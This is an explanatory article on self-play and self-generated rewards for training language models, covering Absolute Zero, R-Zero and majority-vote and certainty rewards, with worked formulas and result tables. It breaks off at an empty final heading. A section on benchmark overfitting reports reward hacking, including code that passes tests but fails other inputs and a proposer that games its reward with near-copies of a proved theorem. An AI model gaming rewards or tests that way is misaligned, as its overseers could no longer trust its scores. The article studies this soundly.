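# Self-play and self-generated reward in training language-model agents, and the risk of overfitting to benchmark-shaped objectives

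## What are self-play and self-generated reward, and what is a benchmark-shaped objective?

In self-play, copies of one model, or one model in different roles, train by setting tasks for each other or competing against each other. Researchers first used it for board games, where a program can improve by playing both sides, and now apply it to large language models. Commonly, one copy of the model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the result. With self-generated reward, the model answers questions that came from elsewhere, but the score for each answer is based on the model's own outputs, for instance on how often its answers agree. Both approaches are meant to reduce the need for human-written problems and answers, which are in limited supply. Researchers mostly judge the results by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a standard way of grading,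 and a model can get better at a benchmark without getting better at much else.

### Learning from a checker

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. Reinforcement learning changes a system's behaviour by rewarding some of its outputs over others. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the next output or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or state. For a mathematics problem, the rollout is some reasoning and an answer. A language-model agent is a model that acts over several steps through tools or commands and sees the results, so its rollout may include dozens of commands and the error messages they return.

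A verifier is whatever decides whether the rollout succeeded. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, list the usual kinds: a comparison of final answers for mathematics, a set of tests for code, a parser for structured output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a mechanical check of this sort supplies the reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write its objective as

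J(θ) = E[ r(y, y*) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the task x and its reference answer y* come from a dataset, and the policy produces the answer y. Training adjusts θ so that the average score r goes up. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, because the formula looks only at the outcome. Somebody still has to supply the tasks and the reference answers, and that is the dependence self-play tries to remove.

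The usual rule for turning rewards into parameter changes is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others for the same task. Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For right-or-wrong marks the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, with k successes in a group of G, so here it is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

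- each success: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- each failure: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

Training raises the probability of the two successful rollouts and lowers that of the six failures, in proportion to their advantages, which sum to zero over the group. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if an agent issues forty commands and fails because the thirtieth was a mistake, training penalizes all forty.

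If all eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also all 0 if every attempt fails, since the mean is then 0. In both cases the group provides no training signal, because there is no success to contrast with a failure. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts has this result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% for a task the policy solves half the time and about two thirds for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates. A task's value for training therefore depends on the current policy as well as on the task, and a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. This is a large part of the argument for generating tasks during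 training.

The division by the standard deviation is contentious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, and that dropping it shrinks the signal from hard questions with only a few correct answers. Bay and Yearick's formulas imply that a question with one correct rollout in eight produces an update 66% as strong as a question with an even split under GRPO, and 44% as strong without the division, if the contrast between right and wrong rollouts is otherwise equal.

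Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. A second model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is above 99%. Training the second model to succeed every time would double its pass@1 but hardly change its pass@8, so reporting both gives more information about what a model has learned than reporting either alone.

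### Why board games were easier

TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon from random starting weights by playing against itself. At each turn it scored every legal move and played the one with the best expected outcome, and the final result of the game corrected its estimates. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a version with only the raw board as input reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. With hand-designed features added, the program came close to the best human players.

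DeepMind's AlphaZero dropped the hand-designed features and learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A look-ahead search picked the moves for both sides, the rules determined a final score of −1, 0 or +1, and the network learned to predict both the result and the search's choices. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

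In both cases, the rules supplied endless new positions and an exact score. Tesauro noted that a simulated game offers potentially unlimited experience, while a program learning to trade might have only a fixed set of historical prices. A copy of the player is also a convenient opponent because it is always as strong as the player. Backgammon's dice pushed TD-Gammon into varied positions, but in games without dice, a program may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works only against itself. Unfamiliar opponents have since exposed this weakness in much stronger systems.

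Unlike chess, language has no rules that generate the tasks worth practising, and for most requests no procedure can check whether an answer is right. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the goal is general ability on open-ended problems, whereas a game program has to master only one game, and that self-play at the scale of language models is often unstable. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls such self-play "surprisingly brittle" because methods improve early, then level off or get worse.

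### Tasks, answers and opposition

A method for language models needs a source of tasks, a way to judge answers, and something to act as the opponent by keeping the tasks hard enough as the model improves. Most of the literature falls into three families, depending on how methods meet these needs.

The first type has a proposer (also called the challenger or conjecturer), which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. It also relies on a check outside the model. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) sets out the steps for coding tasks. The proposer writes a program and an input, such as a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, with the input [3, 1, 3]. A computer runs the program, and the output, [1, 3], becomes the reference answer. A filter called a data gate then determines whether the task enters the training pool. The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.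 Absolute Zero is the best-known system of this type. The proposer and solver are opposed through the proposer's reward, which usually depends on the solve rate, the fraction of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed.

Running the program grounds the reward, meaning that it ties the reward to something outside the model. A verifier establishes whether a solution is correct, but it does not establish whether training on the task would help the solver (*CompassPlay*, 2026). For agents, the proposer can write a whole environment instead of a single question. Liu and colleagues write environments as short programs with one function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. Their smallest example is a game of guessing a five-letter word in six tries.

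In the second family, the questions are given and only the reward is self-generated. The reward may come from the model's confidence, its own judgement of its answers, or a majority vote among them. These methods have no opponent, so they are not self-play in the strict sense, though self-play and self-generated reward often appear together.

The third family is the closest to chess. Two copies of a model play a language game against each other, and the rules of the game decide who wins. SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues count among the closest forerunners of their own work, trains models on multi-turn, zero-sum language games. Tasks, scores and opponents are all easy to generate this way, but researchers have to show that skill at the game carries over to other tasks.

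Real systems mix these. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero has a proposer write the questions and uses the solver's majority answer as the key, so neither the questions nor the key depends on anything external. SPICE also has a proposer, but it draws both question and answer from a document. This difference matters more than the fact that both are called self-play. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank checks from strongest to weakest: proof checkers, running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that stronger self-improvement tends to go with stronger checks, but describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Zhao and colleagues trained coding models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues went up to 30 billion.

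### Four kinds of overfitting to a benchmark

In statistics, a model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training sample and then does worse on new data. The claim that a language model has overfitted to a benchmark can mean any of four things.

Overfitting to a benchmark may refer to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A model can then recall answers that it appears to work out. Self-play without external problems does not rule this out, because the base model was trained on a great deal of text, possibly including the test, before self-play began.

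A benchmark-shaped objective is one whose tasks, format or grading copy those of a benchmark, even if no test question leaks. The experiments in *CompassPlay* include a borderline case. The proposer writes coding tasks, and gets a higher reward for a task if training on it would move the solver's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on 32 reference problems. Those problems come from the training portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the evaluation includes MATH500, which comes from the same collection. This overlap seems to have had little effect. Compared with a reward based on difficulty alone, the method gained 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on OlympiadBench, a different set, and a single run that trained only the solver beat both methods on MATH500. But all five mathematics sets in the evaluation are graded on the final answer, so they cannot show whether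 the gain extends to problems graded in other ways.

A third possibility is that the model exploits gaps in the grader to earn the reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a program can pass every test in a suite but fail on other inputs. Proposers can also hack their reward. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and received a higher reward for new theorems whose proofs would train the solver in a similar direction. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, and many changed only the names.

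The last kind arises when researchers try many variants and keep the one with the best score, and it involves no misbehaviour by the model. Suppose twenty variants all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 500 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will be about four points too high by chance. Many published gains are no bigger than that. Deciding in advance which scores to report helps with part of the problem. For example, the main results in *CompassPlay* average eleven evaluations late in training, where picking the best checkpoint would have inflated the method's score. But this doesn't correct for selection in which methods get written up.

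Inflated benchmark scores need different remedies depending on their cause. Testing a model on new questions in the same format removes the advantage from memorised answers and from selecting a model that scored well by luck. It doesn't remove the advantage from training on that format or from exploiting gaps in the grader.

### Reward, score and use

All four depend on the distinction between the reward during training, the score on a benchmark, and the system's value in real use. In chess these are nearly the same, because winning games is the reward, the test and the purpose.

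Even in chess, though, the training reward is a poor measure of progress. A program that plays itself averages a score of zero however well it plays, so Silver and colleagues had to measure AlphaZero against other programs to see it improve. The same holds for a proposer and solver. If the proposer keeps finding tasks that the solver gets right half the time, the solver's average reward stays near one half whether its ability rises or falls. A self-generated reward can also be misleading, since agreement among a model's answers may increase while the answers are wrong.

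Benchmarks then have to serve as the outside opponent, but they only approximate what people want. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising hard enough against a learned reward model made true quality peak and then fall, and they expect that any fixed benchmark will eventually be gamed. A coding agent, for example, is rewarded in training when its patch passes the tests, and its benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of bugs for which its patches pass. How useful a patch is in practice depends on whether the software's maintainers would accept it and could still work with it a year later, which no test suite checks.

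## How does a model set itself tasks it can learn from?

A model that writes its own exercises needs a correct answer to each one, and the exercises must be neither trivial nor impossible at its current ability. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, May 2025) gets the answers by running programs and controls the difficulty through the proposer's reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards its proposer in a similar way but has no program to run, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

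### The Absolute Zero loop

A single model plays both roles in Absolute Zero. Each task is a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The researchers supply one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, and the base model writes a stock of others before training begins. Then these steps repeat:

1. The model reads a few earlier triplets, with an instruction to write something different, and proposes a new program and input.
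2. Python runs the program. The proposal fails if the program raises an error, returns nothing, uses a package from a banned list, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the reference answer and the triplet joins the stock.
3. The model attempts the task with part of the triplet hidden, and Python checks the attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both its proposals and its answers.

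The type of task depends on which part is hidden. In deduction, the solver predicts the output, as in the earlier example of sorting [3, 1, 3] and removing duplicates. In abduction, the solver gets the same program and its output, [1, 3], and has to find an input that produces it. Both [3, 1] and [1, 1, 3] count as correct, because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.

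In induction tasks, the solver has to write the program itself. The proposer takes a program already in the stock and writes several new inputs for it and a short description, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs, and its program must also work on the other half. Without the hidden pairs, the solver could pass with a program that just lists the pairs it was shown.

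Zhao and colleagues write the objective, in slightly condensed form, as

J(θ) = E[ r_propose(τ, π_θ) + λ · r_solve(y, y*) ],

where τ is a proposed task, π_θ is the model with parameters θ, y is its answer, y* is the reference answer, and λ sets the weight of solving relative to proposing. Unlike in ordinary RLVR, the model produces τ as well as y, so every update changes the tasks too.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. To score a proposal, the system has the solver attempt it n times and computes the solve rate s. The proposer's reward is

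r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

A proposal that fails Python's checks counts as badly formatted. Training then converts each reward to an advantage by comparing it with the average for the same role and task type. This uses six averages, whereas GRPO would compute a separate one for each individual task.

### How hard should a task be?

In the general scheme, the proposer's reward represents how much the model would improve by training on the task. Measuring that directly would take a training run per task, so systems use the solve rate, s, as a proxy and convert it into a reward in different ways. R-Zero's reward is 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, before a penalty for repetition. SPICE, which draws its questions from documents, gives a valid question a reward of exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02), in the notation of Yu and colleagues, where v is the variance of the solver's results. For right-or-wrong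 marks, v = s(1 − s). The last column below is the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail, if s is the true probability of success.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Eight attempts all alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 34% |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 34% |

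The reward formula used by Zhao and colleagues is highest for the hardest task that the solver completes at least once, although they say it is highest for tasks of "moderate difficulty". Yu and colleagues also place this reward's peak near a solve rate of zero.

The description and the formula conflict less than they seem to, though, because the proposer rarely gets the top reward on very hard tasks. If the solver's chance of success is p, the expected reward over n attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n, where the second term accounts for cases where every attempt fails and the reward is zero. With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65 when p ≈ 0.26. It is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and only 0.07 at p = 0.01. An eight-attempt version would therefore give the highest average reward to fairly hard tasks, not nearly impossible ones. With more attempts, the peak moves towards p = 0, reaching about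 0.06 at 64 attempts.

The simplest argument for tasks of medium difficulty is that GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. At a success probability of 0.01 or 0.99, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. The argument applies less exactly to Absolute Zero, which compares rewards across all tasks of the same type. Eight failures at one task still count as below average, so training makes those answers less likely, but the model has no successful answer to move towards.

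Huang and colleagues give a more formal argument. They cite earlier work showing that the distance between the current solver S and an optimal one S* is at least proportional to the variance of the solver's reward:

D_KL(S‖S*) ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²),

where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and β is a constant that controls how strongly training preserves randomness. The right-hand side is largest at p = 1/2. But this is only a lower bound. For a task that the solver nearly always fails, the bound is close to zero, while the true distance could be large. I.e. the inequality guarantees that there is something to learn from middling tasks, without showing that there is less to learn from hard ones.

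Harder tasks also have a benefit under GRPO, which reinforces rare solutions more strongly. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success gets 1.0 when half the attempts succeed. The update as a whole is still weaker than when half succeed, but Absolute Zero's formula gives 1.75 times as much reward for a solve rate of 1/8 as for 1/2. None of the experiments covered here changes only the shape of the reward, so which shape is better remains open.

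Later work questions whether the solve rate is a good signal. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that a solver's uncertainty about a question is a poor guide to whether the question calls for a tool or would improve the solver's tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the question writer when several solvers disagree. Self-play SWE-RL, a system for software agents, keeps the solve rate and applies it to bugs that the model introduces and then tries to fix.

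### R-Zero and its majority-vote labels

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and trains them separately. In each iteration, the proposer (Huang and colleagues' "challenger") first writes competition-style mathematics problems while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the share of answers that match the most common one replaces s in the reward. The system then subtracts a penalty equal to the fraction of the batch worded much like that problem, and sets negative totals to zero.

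After five updates of this kind, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate problems. A problem enters the solver's training set only if three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the most common answer becomes its label. The solver then trains for 15 updates with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The proposer is also prompted for a final answer, but the system doesn't use it as the label.

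"Solve rate" is a misleading name, because the system measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. If five of ten answers agree on a wrong result, the proposer gets the full reward and the solver may then train on the mistake, but if all ten agree on a wrong result, the proposer gets nothing. If a question has two possible answers and the solver guesses at random, the proposer's average reward is about 0.75, although the solver may have nothing to learn from the question.

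The filter removes the problems with the most trustworthy labels, those on which nine or ten answers agree, because it treats them as too easy. It also removes problems with fewer than three matching answers, which Huang and colleagues defend as quality control, since such problems are often ambiguous or badly posed. But the better the proposer gets at finding difficult problems, the less reliable the labels are likely to be. Absolute Zero avoids this trade-off because Python computes the output of a hard program as reliably as that of an easy one.

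The labels did become less accurate with each iteration. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of three iterations and treated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. Measured this way, label accuracy was 79% after the first iteration, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. In a second check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, the figures for the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model were 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8%, then 42.2% after a fourth iteration. The checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the absolute accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep fall.

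Over the same period the questions became harder. The solver from the end of the first iteration got 59% right on the first set of questions and 47% on the third, judged against GPT-4o. On the first set, later solvers scored 57% after the second iteration and 61% after the third. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the results show no clear progress on those questions after the first iteration.

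The labels were even less accurate when a single model both wrote and answered the questions. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.6% over three iterations, and the model's mathematics score dropped after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but this bias can't affect its reference answers because Python computes them.

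### R-Zero's results by iteration

The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, rounded to one decimal place. OctoThinker models derive from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Qwen3 models come from Alibaba. In the "untrained proposer" column, the solver trained on questions from a proposer that had no training of its own.

| Base model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
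|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Both Qwen models made at least three quarters of their gain in the first iteration, when the labels were most accurate. The 4B model fell to 46.5 after a fourth iteration. Huang and colleagues point out that label noise can't fully explain the decline, because a 0.6B model began to decline when its labels were still 70.6% accurate, while the 4B model kept improving until accuracy was below 50%.

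The apparent gain also depends on the untrained model's score, which differs between published evaluations. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's score from 37.4 to 55.5. Yu and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, reran R-Zero and got 51.6 before training and 54.2 after. The trained model's scores are about a point apart, but the gain is 18 points in one paper and under 3 in the other. Perhaps the base model often failed to give its answer in the expected format in the first evaluation, in which case much of the gain there would come from learning the format.

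Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tested a variant of R-Zero more strictly. They trained for five iterations, averaged three runs, and reported the final iteration instead of the best. Qwen3-4B improved from 30.1 to 38.3 on their six mathematics benchmarks, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 38.9 to 39.4. They trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers rather than majority votes, so this isn't a direct replication. Still, the 8B result makes me less confident that R-Zero's steady gains at that size would continue in a longer run.

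Training Qwen3-4B directly on a human-labelled set of mathematics problems gave an average score of 49.0, almost the same as R-Zero's best. Training on the labelled set after R-Zero gave 51.3 at the best checkpoint. On these benchmarks, at least, training on the model's own noisy questions worked about as well as training on the labelled ones, and doing both worked better than either alone.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether R-Zero's gains came mainly from writing questions that resemble the tests. They removed the instruction to write mathematics, so the proposer also produced commonsense and logic questions. The 4B model's scores hardly changed, and the 8B model's score on AMC, a set of competition problems, rose from 61.7 to 65.5. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on mathematical subject matter, though they could still depend on the answer format, since a majority vote needs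 short answers that a program can compare.

### Absolute Zero's results

Absolute Zero trained only on coding tasks, yet its largest gains were in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics average rose by 10.9 points, from 27.5 to 38.4, and the coding average rose by 3.2. When it started from the code-specialised version of that model, the mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1, and the coding average rose by 5.0.

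Two existing models started from the same code model as Absolute Zero but were trained by reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics, compared with Absolute Zero's 15.2, so the self-written tasks do seem to have transferred better. Four other models trained on human-written coding problems started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. Including them lowers the average gain for the six models to 0.65 points, which exaggerates Absolute Zero's advantage. Both Absolute Zero models ended only one or two points above the instruction-tuned model.

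Absolute Zero's main result was an overall average of 50.4 for its code model. The best earlier model trained on human-written questions, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics questions. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same base, so the choice of base model accounts for the lead. The overall average also gives coding and mathematics equal weight, which helps a method that improves both. In mathematics alone, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 41.6, ahead of both Absolute Zero models.

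Larger code models gained more, with overall averages rising by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Nearly all of this trend comes from mathematics, where the gains were 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, while the coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6. The 14B model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model, 20.2 against 23.9, so some of its extra gain may be recovery from an artificially low start. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from SimpleRL, which uses human-written questions.

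Some of the benchmarks are also very small. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. The plain 7B model improved from 6.7 to 13.3 on the 2024 test and from 3.3 to 13.3 on the 2025 test, which is five more correct answers in total.

Yu and colleagues put Absolute Zero and R-Zero side by side on the same base models and nine benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
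|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner (232,000 questions from the web) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The comparison uses its own run of R-Zero but takes the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper, so I wouldn't read much into the difference of about a point between R-Zero and Absolute Zero. More notably, exact answers did not put Absolute Zero clearly ahead. Its reference answers are reliable but all concern short programs, whereas R-Zero's less reliable answers are for problems much closer to those in the tests.

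### What does training the proposer add?

A simpler system would ask a model for problems and train only the solver. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the plain 7B model, which averaged 39.8 overall before training. Training only the solver raised the average to 45.4, and training both roles raised it to 46.8, so about four fifths of the 7-point gain came without any reward for the proposer. Because the two roles share parameters, even the unrewarded proposer changed as the solver learned. Zhao and colleagues accept that training the proposer may not be the most important part of the system, and suggest that learning the two roles together may cause some interference.

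Task variety mattered more. The average fell to 43.8 when the proposer worked from a fixed prompt and saw no earlier triplets to differ from. It also fell to 43.8 without induction tasks, and to 43.3 with training on deduction alone. In each case, most of the drop was in mathematics.

R-Zero offers a cleaner test because its proposer is a separate model, so an untrained proposer stays fixed. By the end of the first iteration, the trained proposer was ahead of the untrained one by 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.3 for OctoThinker-3B and 0.8 for OctoThinker-8B. All four differences favor the trained proposer, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the standard error on a single benchmark was often 1 to 3 points in the three-run experiments of Dineen and colleagues, so I would want repeated runs before relying on most of these differences.

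The benefit may be modest partly because the proposer does not keep generating problems at the difficulty that earns the most reward. In the unmodified baseline runs of Dineen and colleagues, mean difficulty rose between the first and second iterations from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. The filter accepts only problems between 0.3 and 0.7, so by the second iteration the average proposal was too hard to be used for training the solver.

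## Can a model reward itself when nothing outside checks its answers?

R-Zero's benchmark scores rose even as its majority-vote labels became less accurate. This is hard to interpret because the questions changed along with the labels. Other researchers have kept the questions fixed, so that only the reward comes from the model. In most of their experiments, accuracy rises at first, sometimes as fast as it does with rewards based on true answers, and then falls.

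### Four rewards that a model can compute

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used one model both to write responses and to grade them. As Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, describe the method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, scores their quality, and trains on the scores. The updated model then writes and grades the next batch. The reward is

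r(x, y) = g_θ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and g_θ the grade from the model with parameters θ. It measures the model's opinion of the response as a whole.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the grade with a vote. The policy answers a question N times, and each attempt earns

r(x, y_i) = 1 if ans(y_i) = maj(y_1, …, y_N), and 0 otherwise,

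where ans extracts the final answer and maj finds the most common one. The name reflects the original use, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing their answers. This reward measures consistency.

Certainty rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, so they need no vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several versions. Intuitor uses "self-certainty", the average distance of the model's next-token distribution from a uniform one, while entropy minimisation penalises the average spread of that distribution:

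self-certainty: r = (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL(U ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t))

entropy minimisation: r = −(1/|y|) Σ_t H(π_θ(· | x, y_<t))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and H is entropy. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model assigns 70% probability to one token and 10% to each of the others, the two rewards for that step are 0.43 and −0.94. If it assigns 97% and 1% instead, the rewards rise to 2.08 and −0.17. Both rewards increase as the model becomes more confident, whether or not its answer is correct.

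Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, split the grade into a checklist. Another model turns each prompt into K requirements beforehand, and the model in training decides whether its response meets each one:

R(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k v_θ(x, y, c_k),

where v_θ is 1 if the verdict on requirement c_k is yes, and 0 if it is no. In one of their examples, the response must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and consist of three bullet points. A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. Averaging over items also reduces random error in the reward, whose variance is at most 1/(4K) if the errors on different items are independent. It does nothing about a verifier that is too lenient on every item.

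### Sharpening, one question at a time

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 55% of its samples and the right answer in the other 45%. In a large enough sample the wrong answer wins the vote, so majority-vote training makes it more common, and it wins the next vote more easily. He and colleagues derive the size of each step. If training fully optimises the majority reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous policy, the share of the majority answer goes from p to

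p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the accuracy on this question, and on one with the shares reversed, would change as follows:

| Right answer's initial share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 23% | 10% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 77% | 90% | 96% | 98.5% |

This process, called sharpening, moves probability onto answers the model already favoured. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share tends to 100%, assuming that the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share. Real training takes one gradient step per vote, so the share changes more slowly than in the table. Small groups also make the first assumption doubtful for close questions. With eight samples and random tie-breaking, the answer with a 55% share wins only 61%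 of votes, so a few early votes could determine which answer becomes dominant.

Suppose the right answer has a 55% share on 60% of the questions in a set and a 45% share on the rest. Training raises accuracy from 51% towards 60%, although the leading answer doesn't change on any question. With enough samples, a majority vote among the untrained model's answers would already have scored about 60%. Training also lowers average pass@8 from over 99% to 60%.

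Experiments on single problems gave similar results. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a certainty reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only three problems. Two answers became correct and one became incorrect. On the other 22 problems, training only made the model more confident.

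### What the theory guarantees

Self-reward can raise accuracy in the example above because the model is better at choosing among its answers than at producing one. This is the generation-verification gap, which Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define as

V_N − G,

where G is the average quality of a single response and V_N is the average quality of the response that the model itself picks out of N. If the model picks by majority vote, G is 51% in the example and V_N approaches 60%, so the gap is about nine points. Training closes the gap by raising G. Once the model gives the same answer every time, picking among its answers makes no difference, and the reward has nothing left to teach. Further progress would require the model to get better at judging as well.

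The size of the gap depends on the task and the model. There seems to be a gap in fiction, at least when another language model is the judge. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and choose one by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judged the chosen stories better than single stories, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B model.

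Fu and colleagues claim the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They don't analyse written grades. Their reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the current policy, log π_t(y | x), which makes it a kind of certainty reward. Their central quantity is

κ = E[1/π(y* | x)],

where y* is the model's own most likely response. κ is 1 for a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt, and it is huge for an unsure one. If a response is 200 tokens long and even the likeliest token never has more than a 90% chance, κ is over a billion.

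In one theoretical analysis, a single round of training can fail badly. The worst-case failure rate is at least of the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where κ₀ is the initial value of κ, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is the number of samples. With repeated rounds, the error in this analysis shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the influence of κ₀ decays exponentially.

The guarantee for repeated rounds rests on three assumptions. The model class must contain the policy that best satisfies the training objective, the most likely response must have at least some minimum probability, and it must be more likely than the second most likely response by some minimum margin. The last two must hold in every round, so they partly assume the stability that the theory is meant to explain.

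A bigger limitation is that "optimal" in these theorems means most likely under the model, not correct. In the example where the model gives a wrong answer 55% probability, if each answer is treated as a single response, training that raises this probability to 100% lowers κ from 1.8 to its ideal value of 1. The theory therefore explains why self-rewarding makes a model consistent. The model becomes more accurate only if its most likely answers were right to begin with, which the theorems don't assume. He and colleagues' main condition for success is that the model's initial confidence goes with correctness. When it doesn't, they find that self-generated rewards do harm.

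### Gains that reverse

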